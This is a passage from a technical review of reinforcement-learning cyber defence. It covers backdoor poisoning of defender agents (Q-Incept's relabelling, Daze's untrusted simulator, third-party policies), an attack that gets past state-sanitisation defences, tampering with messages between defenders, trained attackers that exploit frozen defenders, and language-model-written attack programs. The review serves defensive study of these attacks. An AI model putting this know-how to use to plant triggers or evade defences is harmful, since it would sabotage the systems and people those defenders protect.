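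r = 1 − γV(s′) if the agent took the target action, and r = −γV(s′) if it did not

Here V(s′) is the return the attacker expects from the next state onwards. The agent values an action at r + γV(s′), so the two V terms cancel. The target action is then worth exactly 1 and every other action 0, whatever happens afterwards.

But V(s′) can be very large. Rathbun and colleagues illustrate this with a tiny environment in which the agent makes a single choice. The target action ends the episode with no reward. The other action leads to a state where the agent earns 1 point at every step from then on, which is worth γ/(1 − γ) in total, or 99 points when γ = 0.99. The environment's own rewards are all between 0 and 1, but TrojDRL would need a c of more than 49.5 to make the target action look better, and SleeperNets would have to record a reward of −99 for the other action.

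Forged rewards of this size are easy to spot. Many training programs also routinely clip rewards to a fixed range, which would remove most of the forgery even if no one were looking for it. If the attacker has to stay between 0 and 1, it can at most record 1 for the target action and 0 for the other, which leaves the target action worth 1 and the other still worth 99.

TrojDRL can also force the agent to take the target action during training. This doesn't help the attacker in the example, because it only gives the agent more experience of the action ending the episode.

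### Relabelling good decisions

The newer attack, Q-Incept, changes the record of what the agent did. Suppose Blue restores the operational server just in time and the network then stays clean. The attacker inserts the trigger into the stored observation, replaces Restore with Sleep, and sets the reward to 0, the highest that CAGE 2 allows. The edited record then shows that Blue saw the trigger, did nothing, and the network stayed clean. Rathbun and colleagues call this method "inception".

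The attack repeats the following steps throughout training:

1. The agent plays as usual, and the attacker notes the highest and lowest rewards so far.
2. The attacker trains a Q-network of its own on the agent's genuine experience. It uses this network to estimate how much better or worse each action was than the agent's average.
3. It selects a fixed share of the steps, favouring those with very good or very bad actions, and inserts the trigger into their observations.
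4. If the action was good, the attacker replaces it with the target action and records the highest reward. If the action was bad, the attacker leaves it in place and records the lowest reward, which teaches the agent that ignoring the trigger ends badly.
5. It adjusts the reward of the preceding step in the opposite direction, again within the natural range. Without this correction, the agent might learn to seek out or avoid the situations that come before a trigger.

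In the small example, the attacker can take a record of the profitable action and relabel it as the target action. The target action then appears to earn a bonus of 1 as well as the 99 points that follow.

| Rewards in the example (γ = 0.99) | Apparent value of the target action | Apparent value of the other action |
|---|---|---|
| No tampering | 0 | 99 |
| TrojDRL or SleeperNets, limited to 0–1 | 1 | 99 |
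| Inception, limited to 0–1 | 100 | 99 |

Rathbun and colleagues prove that, in an idealised version of the attack, the best policy an agent can learn from the altered environment always takes the target action when it observes the trigger, and otherwise acts as well as the best clean policy. The proof assumes that the attacker knows the true value of every action. The result also applies only if the agent finds the best policy, which may not happen in real training.

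### CAGE 2 beside six other environments

The researchers trained PPO agents in seven environments and limited all three attacks to the natural range of rewards. The success rate in the table is the average probability that the agent takes the target action when it observes the trigger. The last two columns give the return without the trigger. All figures are averages over five training runs.

| Environment | Target action | Steps poisoned | Q-Incept success | SleeperNets success | TrojDRL success | Return after Q-Incept | Return, never poisoned |
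|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q*bert (Atari) | Move right | 0.3% | 100% | 55.6% | 22.5% | 18,381 | 17,322 |
| Frogger (Atari) | Move down | 0.3% | 100% | 0.0% | 4.4% | 392.3 | 380.4 |
| Pacman (Atari) | Do nothing | 0.3% | 100% | 11.3% | 13.5% | 583.0 | 628.7 |
| Breakout (Atari) | Do nothing | 0.1% | 100% | 100% | 99.3% | 460.8 | 476.5 |
| Safety Car (robot navigation) | Accelerate | 0.1% | 100% | 87.0% | 54.0% | 12.00 | 12.03 |
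| CAGE 2 | Do nothing | 1% | 93.2% | 0.1% | 5.6% | −45.49 | −45.17 |
| Highway Merge (driving) | Merge right | 10% | 61.6% | 1.5% | 1.2% | 14.85 | 15.17 |

This is the best available measurement of how CAGE 2 differs from standard benchmarks, because the same researchers ran the same attacks on all of them. The three attacks were about equally effective on Breakout, but the two older ones hardly worked on CAGE 2.

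Rathbun and colleagues also tried several poisoning rates on CAGE 2:

| Steps poisoned | Q-Incept: success / return | SleeperNets: success / return | TrojDRL: success / return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 30.6% / −44.2 | 0.0% / −57.8 | 0.0% / −39.3 |
| 1% | 93.2% / −45.5 | 0.1% / −50.2 | 5.6% / −53.1 |
| 1.5% | 100% / −51.0 | 0.5% / −41.4 | 2.2% / −52.8 |
| 2% | 98.6% / −49.4 | 1.9% / −50.7 | 5.1% / −64.4 |

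The paper's appendix gives slightly different figures for Q-Incept at 0.5%, a success rate of 30.1% and a return of −48.6.

Halving the poisoning rate from 1% to 0.5% cuts the success rate by two thirds, so the attacker has little room for error. The 93.2% success rate is an average, with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. For example, four runs at 100% and one at 66% would produce almost exactly these figures.

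The backdoor would not have been apparent from the returns. At 1% poisoning, the defender scored within half a point of an unpoisoned defender, whose score had a standard deviation of almost 16 points. With that much variation, the drop of four to six points at the higher poisoning rates would not have stood out either. For the same reason, TrojDRL's return of −39.3 at 0.5% does not show that poisoning improved the defender.

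The attack depends on relabelling. When Rathbun and colleagues left it out and kept everything else, including the choice of steps and the forged rewards, the attack's success rate on CAGE 2 stayed below 5%.

### Why is CAGE 2 harder to poison?

Rathbun and colleagues say the reasons are unclear. They suspect that the large number of actions and the choice of Sleep, which they consider a bad move in every situation, may both contribute.

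SleeperNets probably fails partly because the defender has so many actions to choose from. If it has the standard 145 actions and tries them equally often, it chooses Sleep in fewer than 1% of steps. Training lasted 5 million steps, so at a poisoning rate of 1% about 50,000 of them contained the trigger, and only about 345 of those would also contain Sleep. The agent would therefore see very few examples of the behaviour the attacker wants it to learn. This explanation works less well for TrojDRL, which can force the target action, or for Q-Incept, which writes it into the record. By the end of training on CAGE 2, Q-Incept was relabelling about 87% of the steps it poisoned, compared with roughly half in most other environments. Having many actions might still hinder Q-Incept indirectly, by making it harder for the attacker's Q-network to learn which actions are good.

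The choice of target action seems less important. Q-Incept achieved 100% attack success in Frogger with 0.3% of steps poisoned, even though the target action, moving down, can lose the game at once if done at the wrong moment. In theory, a harmful target action should not matter much to Q-Incept, because the relabelled records pair it with the outcomes of better actions.

The type of trigger is also an unlikely cause, because Safety Car used the same kind of extra bit as CAGE 2 and was one of the easiest environments to poison.

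Part of the difference may come from measuring poisoning as a percentage of training steps. Training ranged from 100,000 steps for Highway Merge to 40 million for Pacman. Multiplying the training length by the poisoning rate slightly overestimates the number of poisoned steps, because the attacker waits for the first 4% to 10% of training while its Q-network learns.

| Environment | Training steps | Steps poisoned | Approximate number | Q-Incept success |
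|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Car | 3 million | 0.05% | 1,500 | 100% |
| Q*bert | 15 million | 0.01% | 1,500 | 21.1% |
| Q*bert | 15 million | 0.03% | 4,500 | 98.3% |
| Breakout | 15 million | 0.05% | 7,500 | 100% |
| Frogger | 10 million | 0.1% | 10,000 | 89.5% |
| Highway Merge | 100,000 | 10% | 10,000 | 61.6% |
| CAGE 2 | 5 million | 0.5% | 25,000 | 30.6% |
| Pacman | 40 million | 0.1% | 40,000 | 60.1% |
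| CAGE 2 | 5 million | 1% | 50,000 | 93.2% |

Measured by the number of poisoned steps, CAGE 2 is still hard to poison, but it is no longer clearly harder than every Atari game. Q-Incept needed a poisoning rate about 33 times as high on CAGE 2 as on Q*bert, but only about 11 times as many poisoned steps. Pacman looks about as hard to poison as CAGE 2, though its five runs differed widely at the 0.1% rate.

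The accuracy of the attacker's value estimates may matter too. When Rathbun and colleagues gave the attacker an already fully trained Q-network on Highway Merge, the success rate rose from 61.6% to 93.4%. Value estimates could also be inaccurate on CAGE 2, because its 52-bit observations do not reveal the true state of the simulated network, which makes good decisions harder to recognise. Repeating the test on CAGE 2 would show whether this is so. Changing the target action would also be useful, as would using MiniCAGE, whose merged decoys leave only about 54 actions.

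### Who could alter the training data?

Q-Incept needs write access to the computer on which the defender learns, which probably means malware that can edit the computer's memory. An intruder on the defended network would not normally have this access, because training takes place in a simulator, usually before anyone installs the defender. An attacker with that access might find it simpler to replace the finished policy. Planting a backdoor through the data has the advantage that the victim runs the training and could inspect every line of code without finding anything wrong.

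Rathbun and colleagues advise developers to isolate their training systems. Q-Incept may also be detectable from the extra computing it needs. On Q*bert, training ran at 730 steps per second under Q-Incept and 1,038 under SleeperNets, though the researchers expect an attacker could narrow this gap.

An attacker who writes the simulator needs no access to the victim's computer. *Beware Untrusted Simulators* (Rathbun, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack called Daze, in which a dishonest developer neither changes nor sees the rewards. The simulator occasionally adds the trigger to an observation. If the agent responds with the target action, the simulator does not carry it out. It shows the agent the same situation without the trigger and lets it choose again, so the agent loses nothing by obeying. If the agent does anything else, the simulator replaces its choices with random actions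 for several steps, which usually leads to a poor return.

Daze achieved success rates of 92% to 99% on three simulated robot tasks at a poisoning rate of 1%, and at least 97% on four Atari games at a rate of 0.3%. The backdoor also worked after the researchers transferred two agents to physical robots. They did not test it on network defence, but the method should suit CAGE 2, where random actions would include many needless restorations. A dishonest developer of CybORG would have more power than Daze requires, because that simulator calculates the rewards itself.

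The researchers recommend using open-source or in-house simulators, whose code people can check, but warn that inspection can miss problems. CybORG's code was public, yet the CAGE 2 competition ran on it in 2022 with faults in its rewards and alerts that Emerson and colleagues reported only in 2024. Those faults were accidental, and a deliberate change could be harder to spot. Daze, for example, could pass for domain randomisation, the common practice of randomly varying a simulator so that agents learn to cope with change.

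Other training components can also carry a backdoor. *Fox in the Henhouse* describes an attack through third-party policies that a developer uses during training. These policies take only legitimate actions in the environment. With 3% of the data corrupted, the attack reached a peak success rate above 90% and reduced the victim's return by 80%. In network defence, the equivalent might be a downloaded Red agent used as a training opponent. It would resemble FARLAND's deceptive attacker, which also interfered with learning through its behaviour alone.

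Defences that look for the trigger in a finished agent are not yet reliable. One such defence, state sanitisation, learns from clean observations what normal input looks like and removes whatever does not fit. On Q*bert, it reduced Q-Incept's success rate to 18% while preserving a high return. Rathbun and colleagues then let the attacker run the same defence in advance and train the agent to respond to the traces of the trigger that remained. After that, no setting of the defence both stopped the backdoor and kept the agent useful. The defence also needs clean observations, which are not available if the attacker controls the simulator.

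The CAGE 2 backdoor would probably be easier to remove than one triggered by ordinary alerts. Its trigger is a bit that is always 0 in clean data, so a developer could delete that input. Ordinary alerts would have to stay because the defender needs them to do its job.

### Altering messages between defenders

An attacker can also target the communication between defenders who work as a team. In CAGE 4, altering one of the eight-bit messages between teammates changes what a defender observes without tampering with any sensor.

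In *Finding the Weakest Link*, Standen, Kim and Szabo (2026) studied attacks on messages between cooperating agents. Standen helped to build CybORG, and the paper mentions cyber security as an application, but none of its thirty scenarios models network defence. The scenarios combine five game environments, two ways of communicating and three attack rates. In one environment, agents look for a location on a grid. In two others, predators cooperate to catch prey, and in the remaining two, cars must avoid collisions at junctions.

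The attacker knows everything about the agents and alters some of the messages that one of them receives. It calculates how strongly small changes to each message would affect each agent's decision, then picks the most influential messages and the most vulnerable agent and moments. Simpler attacks only push the agent away from its preferred action, which may do no harm if the second choice is just as good. Standen, Kim and Szabo therefore also tried pushing the agent towards the action it rated worst. They tried a compromise as well, which favours bad actions but gives more weight to how easy they are to induce.

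The attack had a greater effect than existing attacks in half of the thirty scenarios, by an average of 42%. The damage depended heavily on how the agents communicated. In the larger traffic game, cars that shared their full observations normally had 0.14 collisions per episode, but they had 18 when the attacker interfered in about half of the steps and pushed them toward the worst action. Cars that had learned to communicate with a vocabulary of only four messages were almost unaffected by the same attack.

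Another attack on the same observation-sharing cars changed the victim's action every time, but collisions hardly increased, evidently because the changes came when the action did not matter. In network defence, too, the harm should depend on which action is changed and when. An attack that makes a defender start the wrong decoy on a quiet network may do no harm, but one that delays restoring the operational server in CAGE 2 can lose the defender 11 points per step.

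Some attacks improved the agents' scores. In the grid game, the return of agents that shared their observations rose from 1.56 to as much as 2.04 when the attacker interfered in about a quarter of the steps. Standen and colleagues conclude that the agents were not as well trained as the attack assumes, so the action an agent rated worst was sometimes better than its first choice.

These attacks rely on changing messages by small amounts, which is impossible with the bits in CAGE 4. Standen and colleagues suggest defending agents that have a fixed set of messages by replacing any altered message with the nearest valid one. This would undo small changes and force the attacker to substitute a whole message. It would not help in CAGE 4, because all 256 combinations of eight bits are valid. An attacker there would also have only 255 alternatives to try for each message.

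The harm a false message could do depends on how much the defenders rely on messages, and in CAGE 4 they may not need to rely on them. Singh and colleagues had each defender warn the others when a remote host accessed one of its decoys. Each warning used three bits to identify the subnet and four to identify the host. To make the warnings more useful, the researchers created an attacker that often scanned other subnets and a defender that chose decoys for 90% of its actions. Even so, the messages helped only a little. The standard attackers mostly scan within their own subnets, so a defender seldom learns much from its teammates.

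Messages can matter more in other settings. In *Learning to Communicate in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (2025), defenders learned to coordinate analysing, blocking and restoring through messages when they had not detected a threat themselves. They did better than a team trained with QMix, another multi-agent learning method. Singh and colleagues also had their defenders report whether they had found signs of compromise, to help their teammates decide when to block traffic. A false report could make a defender cut off a healthy part of the network.

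On an operational network, an intruder between two defenders could alter their messages only if the messages had no cryptographic protection. Standard message authentication lets the receiver check who sent a message and whether anyone has changed it. Like log encryption, authentication does not help if the intruder controls the sending machine. The receiver can limit the damage by analysing a host before acting on a warning about it. In CAGE 4, this takes less time than restoring a healthy host by mistake.

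## Attackers trained against the defender, and the search for defences they cannot exploit, 2022 to 2026

Wolk and colleagues suspected in 2022 that attackers more effective than their RandomMeander script might exist. One way to look for them is to freeze a trained defender and train an attacker against it, as Gleave and colleagues had done with simulated robots.

An attacker can only practise like this if the defender stays the same for long enough, and there are reasons to expect this. In *AI vs. AI*, a poster from the British consultancy Frazer-Nash, Miles points out that military defenders will probably work in places where poor connectivity and safety rules limit retraining, and will face opponents with ample resources. A civilian defender might be a finished product that customers install on their own networks, and an attacker could presumably buy a copy too.

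### A student project in which the attacker learns

*The Art of Digital Deception* (Meijer, 2024), a master's thesis at the University of Edinburgh, starts from the case of the purchased defender and tests it in CAGE 2. Meijer trained the defender with PPO for 4 million steps against the B-line and Meander attackers, with simulated users active throughout. Meijer raised the penalty for restoring a machine from 1 point to 5 because an earlier version of the defender had chosen Restore almost half the time, even when the intruder lacked root access. Under the competition's rules, the defender scored about as well as the twelfth-placed of the eighteen entries.

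The attacker was an adversarial policy that could make only legal moves and could not see the defender's weights or alter its alerts. It first trained for 600,000 steps against a passive defender and learned to disrupt the operational server within 25 steps. When it then met the trained defender, it could not get out of the user subnet, probably because it had never encountered a decoy. It needed a second stage of training, another 2 million steps against the frozen defender.

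Gleave and colleagues had rewarded their attackers only for beating the victim. Meijer found that the equivalent reward did not work in CAGE 2, where Red also has to learn a long sequence of steps. Meijer therefore gave the attacker small rewards for progress, such as gaining root access on a new machine or scanning the operational server, and 25 points for each disruption. In earlier versions of these rewards, the attacker often got stuck retaking a machine that Blue kept restoring, because each recapture earned the reward again. Raising the reward for disruption from 10 to 25 points made it worth moving on.

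The results are averages over 1,000 episodes of 100 steps:

| Attacker | Blue's return | Episodes in which Red gained root access on the operational server | Episodes in which Blue prevented any disruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sleep | 0.0 | 0% | 100% |
| Meander | −27.5 | 0% | 100% |
| B-line | −23.4 | 0.5% | 99.7% |
| Trained attacker | −119.3 | 99.7% | 59.4% |

The trained attacker lowered Blue's score by 92 points more than Meander did and 96 more than B-line. These figures are lower bounds on the defender's exploitability. The attacker also did better when it had more time. In 150-step episodes, Blue prevented disruption only 49.4% of the time.

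Red almost always gained root access on the server but disrupted it in only about 41% of episodes, mainly because Blue often restored the server just in time. These restorations may explain part of Blue's low return. If the test used the same penalty as training, each extra restoration would lose Blue 5 points.

In sample episodes, the attacker sometimes returned to a user machine it had already taken and escalated its privileges there again. The defender tended to respond by restoring that machine or starting a decoy, which gave the attacker another step to use its foothold on an enterprise server. The attacker also learned that it could reach the operational server from any enterprise server, whereas the scripted attackers use only the one where they found its address.

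The return to user machines is a form of deception because it exploits Blue's habits. Using more routes is just better play and might succeed against any defender. Gleave and colleagues had separated these two explanations by hiding the opponent's position from the victim. Without a similar test, it is unclear how much of the damage came from deception. Testing the attacker against other defenders would also help, and Meijer suggests using the competition's winning entries.

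Meijer also had to repair CybORG, whose designers had written this scenario for scripted attackers. For example, Red's observation did not change when Blue evicted it from a machine. The scripts could work without that information, but its absence would have misled a learning attacker.

This is one student's study of one middling defender with an unusual penalty for restoring machines. It shows that a defender can get near-perfect results against both scripts and still have a serious weakness, but not how common such weaknesses are.

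### Best responses in a two-by-two game

A small invented game shows why retraining the defender against its new opponent may not be enough. Suppose Blue has two policies, which are to watch the operational server closely (Guard) or search the rest of the network for intruders (Hunt). Red's two policies are to head straight for the server (Rush) or take over many machines first (Spread). The table gives Blue's average return for each pairing, and Red's payoff is the negative of Blue's.

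| | Rush | Spread |
|---|---|---|
| Guard | −10 | −50 |
| Hunt | −40 | −20 |

Guard works very well against Rush, but Red's best response to Guard is Spread, which makes Blue lose another 40 points. If Blue retrains against Spread, it learns Hunt. Red's best response to Hunt is Rush, and Blue's best response to Rush is Guard, so both sides are back where they began. If each side trains only against the other's latest policy, they can repeat this cycle forever.

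Blue can escape by choosing a policy at random before each episode. If it uses Guard with probability p, its average return is

- against Rush: −10p − 40(1 − p) = 30p − 40
- against Spread: −50p − 20(1 − p) = −20 − 30p

The two both equal −30 when p = 1/3, so Red does equally well with either policy. By the same reasoning, Red should use each of its policies half the time, so that Blue can't gain by changing. This pair of strategies is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither side can gain by switching alone.

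Lanier, Farmer and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Efficient Nash Equilibrium Computation for Cybersecurity Games*, use a definition of exploitability that covers both sides. Let D(i, j) be Blue's payoff when its policy i meets Red's policy j, and A(i, j) Red's payoff. Blue chooses policy i with probability pᵢ, and Red chooses policy j with probability qⱼ. If v_D and v_A are the average payoffs the two sides currently receive, then

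exploitability = max { maxᵢ Σⱼ qⱼ D(i, j) − v_D , maxⱼ Σᵢ pᵢ A(i, j) − v_A }

The first term is what Blue would gain by switching to its best response, and the second is what Red would gain. In the example, Guard against Rush has an exploitability of 40, and the equilibrium has an exploitability of 0. Attacks can still succeed when exploitability is zero. At the equilibrium, Blue loses 30 points per episode, but Red cannot increase that loss by changing its strategy.

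A mixture's exploitability depends on which policies are in the table. Suppose Red develops a third policy, Probe, which provokes an early reaction to identify Blue's policy, then uses Spread against Guard or Rush against Hunt. If probing takes no time, Blue's return is −50 with Guard and −40 with Hunt. Blue's previously unexploitable mixture now averages −43.3 against Probe, so its exploitability is 13.3. Such an attacker is plausible, since Foley and colleagues' defender could tell the two scripted CAGE 2 attackers apart within four steps.

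### What a negative exploitability means

Miles reports on a framework from the defence company BAE Systems in which attackers (Red) and defenders (Blue) take turns training against each other. The resulting defence is a set of policies, each assigned a probability from the equilibrium between the Blue and Red policies trained so far.

| Simulator | How Red learned | Exploitability at first | Exploitability at the end |
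|---|---|---|---|
| CAGE 2 | PPO | 39.52 | −12.50 |
| PrimAITE | Genetic algorithm, which repeatedly varies and selects the best attackers | 0.01938 | 0.0036 |

The simulators score on different scales, so the two rows are not comparable. True exploitability can never be below zero, because Red can always keep its current strategy and gain nothing. The figure for CAGE 2 is negative because Miles measures exploitability with an approximate best response, which is the best attacker that training found. At the end, the newly trained attacker did 12.5 points worse than the attackers Red already had.

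The poster describes this as a reduction of 132% and says that Red was "unable to win". An attack method that had gained 39.52 points no longer gained anything, which is a good sign. But a reduction of more than 100% has no meaning here, and −12.50 is no safer than −1, because either figure would show only that one search for an attack had failed.

A search for weaknesses in a defender can fail because the defence is sound or because the attacker did not learn well enough. *Adaptive Cyber-Defense for Evolving Attacker Capabilities using Reinforcement Learning and Behavior* (Potteiger, Samaddar and Koutsoukos, 2026) gives a clear example of the second. Attackers were trained with PPO against a fixed defender built to the design that won the 2022 CAGE 2 competition. An attacker that learned from CAGE 2's own scoring disrupted the operational server in only 3% of steps. Another attacker, with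 the same legal moves but rewards for each stage of the intrusion, disrupted it in 65% of steps.

### Policy-space response oracles

A method called policy-space response oracles (PSRO) turns the search for an equilibrium into a routine. It starts with a few policies on each side and repeats the following steps:

1. **Estimate the payoffs.** Run every Blue policy against every Red policy in the simulator many times, and enter the average results in a table.
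2. **Solve the small game.** Calculate an equilibrium of the table, which gives each side a mixture of its current policies.
3. **Train best responses.** Use reinforcement learning to train a new Blue policy against Red's mixture and a new Red policy against Blue's mixture.
4. **Repeat.** Add the new policies to the table and start again. Stop when neither new policy does better than the mixture it would join.

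In the invented game, the first round would solve the two-by-two table and find the mixture worth −30 to Blue. Training Red against that mixture might then produce Probe. Once Probe is in the table, randomising no longer hides anything from Red, so Blue's best choice is to use Hunt every time, which returns −40. The next round would train a new Blue policy against Probe.

Each new policy trains against a mixture of the opponent's policies, not just the latest one. The process grew out of an older method, double oracle, which is guaranteed to reach an equilibrium of the full game if the number of policies is finite and every best response is exact. According to *A Scalable Approach to Solving Simulation-Based Network Security Games* (2026), finding an exact best response is intractable in a large network game, so researchers use whatever policy training produces, and the process may stop before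 it reaches an equilibrium.

*Adversarial Deep Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Moving Target Defense* (2019) had already applied double oracle with deep Q-learning to network security, to find policies for an attacker and for a defender that keeps changing its system's configuration. Hammar and Stadler had also looked for security strategies through self-play, in which both sides learn together.

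Palmer, Swaby and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis of Autonomous Cyber-Defence Agents*, a team that includes Miles, applied double oracle to learned network defenders. They found it computationally expensive to train each best response, and tried to speed this up with potential-based reward shaping. This technique adds a bonus to the reward at each step,

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

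where Φ(s) is a score for how promising situation s looks and s′ is the next situation. The agent earns a bonus when it makes progress and loses it again when it falls back. Over an episode the bonuses largely cancel, so they guide learning without changing which policy is best. A bonus of this kind would have avoided the loop in Meijer's early experiments, because Red would have lost the bonus each time Blue restored the machine.

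Palmer and colleagues also let several learning methods propose a best response in each round. The search therefore depends less on one algorithm, and researchers can compare different groups' defenders in the same game.

### CyGym: a simulator built for two players

The CAGE scenarios come with a reward for Blue only, and Red's reward is usually its opposite. *CyGym* (Lanier and Vorobeychik, 2025) gives each side its own goals, so one side's gain need not equal the other's loss. The defender earns value when devices complete their users' tasks, so it loses value by taking too many machines offline as well as by letting the attacker in.

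Each device has a configuration, such as its operating system and installed applications, and a record of whether anyone has compromised it. The defender knows the configuration but has to look for compromises. The attacker knows which devices it has compromised but has to explore to learn their configurations. The attacker's exploits come from a public US database of vulnerabilities. Each one works only on certain configurations, takes some time and succeeds with a set probability. Devices can also join and leave the network during an episode.

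CyGym also models zero-day exploits, which use flaws the defender does not yet know about. Both sides know the probability that the attacker has each exploit in a large collection, but only the attacker knows which ones it has. The defender therefore has to prepare for a range of possible attackers.

Lanier and Vorobeychik used a version of double oracle to study Volt Typhoon, a state-sponsored group that has broken into US critical infrastructure since at least mid-2021. The equilibrium strategies of both sides tended to do better than simple hand-written rules, which is encouraging, but this comparison resembles a test against scripted opponents.

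### Fewer simulations and a bound on the error

Most of PSRO's computing time can go into filling in the table. With n_D Blue policies and n_A Red policies, there are n_D × n_A pairings, so doubling the number of policies on both sides quadruples the work. If each side has 21 policies and every pairing needs 100 episodes, the number used in the official CAGE 4 evaluation, the table requires 44,100 episodes. At the speed of TTCP's example run, these would take about 24 days on a single copy of the simulator.

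Lanier and colleagues reduce this work by simulating only some pairings and predicting the rest. Their method, Regret-Weighted Payoff Sampling (RWPS), trains a group of small neural networks on every result so far and uses them to fill the gaps in the table. It then solves the table many times with different plausible values in the gaps, to see which policies an equilibrium is likely to use. Each missing pairing receives the score

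p̃ᵢ × q̃ⱼ × σ̂ᵢⱼ

where p̃ᵢ and q̃ⱼ are the estimated probabilities of the two policies and σ̂ᵢⱼ measures how much the networks disagree about the result. RWPS usually simulates the pairing with the highest score. Occasionally it picks one at random, in case the networks all agree on a wrong prediction.

Predicted entries may be wrong, so the equilibrium of the estimated table may be exploitable in the true one. The standard bound uses the largest error anywhere in the table:

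exploitability ≤ 2τ, where τ is the largest value of |D̂(i, j) − D(i, j)| or |Â(i, j) − A(i, j)|

The hats mark estimated payoffs. This bound is of little use here, because RWPS deliberately leaves unimportant entries inaccurate. Lanier and colleagues prove a tighter one. Leaving aside a small term for imprecision in solving the table, Blue's possible gain from switching is

gain ≤ 2 × maxᵢ Σⱼ qⱼ |D̂(i, j) − D(i, j)|

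and the same holds for Red with the roles exchanged. In words, an error in Blue's payoffs counts only as much as Red uses the policy concerned. The reason is that no alternative looks better than Blue's current mixture in the estimated table. An alternative can therefore be better in reality only if the table understates the alternative or overstates the mixture. Both errors are averages over the policies Red actually uses, and neither can exceed the maximum in the formula, which is why the factor is 2. A sharper version of the bound counts only errors in these two harmful directions.

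An error thus has no effect if neither side's equilibrium uses the policies in that pairing. When Probe joins the invented game, Blue always uses Hunt and Red can always use Probe. Predicting −20 instead of −50 for Guard against Spread would then do no harm, although the standard bound would allow for an exploitability of up to 60. If the equilibrium uses s_D Blue policies and s_A Red policies, the number of pairings that matter is

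n_D s_A + n_A s_D − s_D s_A

When each side has 21 policies and uses two of them, 80 of the 441 pairings include at least one policy in use. When each side uses twelve, the number rises to 360, which leaves little to save.

The researchers compared RWPS with other methods on two games, over twelve rounds of PSRO, repeated 16 times. One was an artificial game in which hidden qualities of the strategies determine the payoffs. The other was Colonel Blotto, in which two commanders divide their soldiers among several battlefields. Exploitability is given as a fraction of the range of possible payoffs.

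| Method | Simulated episodes | Hidden-quality game | Colonel Blotto |
|---|---|---|---|
| RWPS | 256 | 0.024 | 0.082 |
| Minimum-regret-first search, an older method | 256 | 0.091 | 0.222 |
| Pairings chosen at random | 256 | 0.113 | 0.293 |
| All pairings simulated | 784 | 0.036 | 0.045 |

RWPS clearly beat the other methods that had the same budget. In the hidden-quality game it did about as well as simulating everything, with a third of the episodes, but it received a description of each strategy that made the payoffs easy to predict. In Colonel Blotto, where the equilibrium uses twelve strategies on each side, simulating everything was better. About 62% of the improvement over random choice came from predicting the missing payoffs and 38% from choosing the pairings well.

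The tests on security simulators were much smaller. In CyGym, 25 of the 36 pairings were already known, which left 11 to choose from. RWPS reached its lowest exploitability after simulating one of them, while random choice and minimum-regret-first search needed most of the 11. RWPS did equally well in a new game whose machines are AI agents that an attacker can mislead with hidden instructions. In Cyberwheel, all the methods that simulated any pairings tied.

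Lanier and colleagues checked the new bounds in 240 runs on artificial games, and the bounds held in all of them. The sharpest version was on average a quarter as large as the standard bound, and it typically overstated the true exploitability by a factor of 2.3, compared with 11.4 for the standard one. But calculating it requires the true payoffs, which nobody has in practice. Only a separate bound can be calculated without them, although the paper's conclusion makes this claim for the tighter bounds in general. The separate bound assumes the best possible payoff for every pairing that has not been simulated, and adds a margin for random variation. It requires simulations of all pairings between policies in use, and the factor of 2.3 does not apply to it.

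These bounds also cover only the policies in the table. They limit the damage from wrong payoff estimates, but not from an attacker like Probe that no one has trained yet.

### New attacker actions in CAGE 2

Real attackers also acquire new techniques. Potteiger and colleagues gave Red two new actions in CAGE 2. The first, a denial-of-service action, floods a machine with traffic, which can distract Blue but also stops Red from advancing on that machine until the flood ends. The second, a stealthy exploit, triggers an alert 10% of the time, compared with 95% for the ordinary exploit.

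The attackers trained against two frozen defenders, the competition-winning design and the graph-based KEEP. Their staged rewards came from a behaviour tree, a diagram that divides a goal into subtasks and tracks which ones are complete. When flooding is available, the tree first rewards Red for flooding at least three machines. It then rewards Red for reaching an enterprise server, reaching the operational server and disrupting it repeatedly. The attacker also knows which stage it has reached. The table shows the share of steps in which Red disrupted the operational server, for the best of four training runs:

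| New actions | Winning design, CAGE 2 reward | Winning design, staged reward | KEEP, CAGE 2 reward | KEEP, staged reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3% | 66% | 0% | 0% |
| Denial of service | 4% | 61% | 0% | 43% |
| Stealthy exploit | 7% | 72% | 14% | 71% |
| Both | 24% | 67% | 15% | 63% |

B-line and Meander never disrupted the server. The top row partly answers Meijer's question about stronger defenders. The winning design failed badly against a trained attacker, even one with no new actions, while KEEP kept the server running. But KEEP's average return fell from −14.9 against B-line and −16.8 against Meander to −42.1 against the trained attacker.

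Potteiger and colleagues then continued KEEP's training against a mixture of B-line, Meander and the learned attacker. They left out the winning design because its rule for switching between policies did not fit their training method.

| New actions | Original KEEP against the learned attacker | Adapted KEEP against the learned attacker | Adapted KEEP against B-line (originally −14.9) | Adapted KEEP against Meander (originally −16.8) |
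|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −42.1 | −35.9 | −17.8 | −21.1 |
| Denial of service | −392.4 | −21.3 | −19.1 | −21.5 |
| Stealthy exploit | −757.5 | −55.2 | −24.9 | −21.7 |
| Both | −894.1 | −39.7 | −21.2 | −18.8 |

Adapting recovered most of the lost points. The stealthy exploit raises fewer alerts, which makes the task harder for any defender, but the adapted KEEP lost 55.2 points against it, compared with 757.5 for the original. Most of the original's loss therefore came from a policy that was unprepared for the new technique.

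The adapted defenders did worse against the old attackers, even though training still included them. They lost 19% to 67% more points against B-line and 12% to 29% more against Meander. Potteiger and colleagues call the decrease marginal, which is fair compared with gains of several hundred points, but it would have mattered in the 2022 competition, where fewer than three points separated the top five entries. Without new actions, the trade-off was much less favourable. KEEP gained 6.2 points against the learned attacker but lost 2.9 against B-line and 4.3 against Meander.

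An expert must design the reward tree, so the method may miss strategies the expert did not think of. Attackers written by language models, as in *Trident* (2026), are another way to widen the search.

A more important gap is that the adapted KEEP faced only the learned attacker it had trained against, so its score of −39.7 with both new actions does not measure how exploitable it is. To measure that, the researchers would have to freeze the adapted defender and train a new attacker against it. Gleave and colleagues' retrained runner failed a test of this kind.

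## Attack programs written by language models, 2026

Potteiger and colleagues needed an expert to divide the intrusion into rewarded stages before their attackers could learn. In *Trident*, published in August 2026, Masukawa, Bryant and colleagues instead used language models to look for strategies. One model proposes a plan of attack, a second turns it into a program for the simulated intruder, and the outcome is used to train the first.

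### From a log to a program

An ordinary reinforcement-learning attacker chooses an action at every step. Consulting a language model 500 times per episode would take too long, so Masukawa and colleagues have it write a complete strategy in advance. One round of training works as follows:

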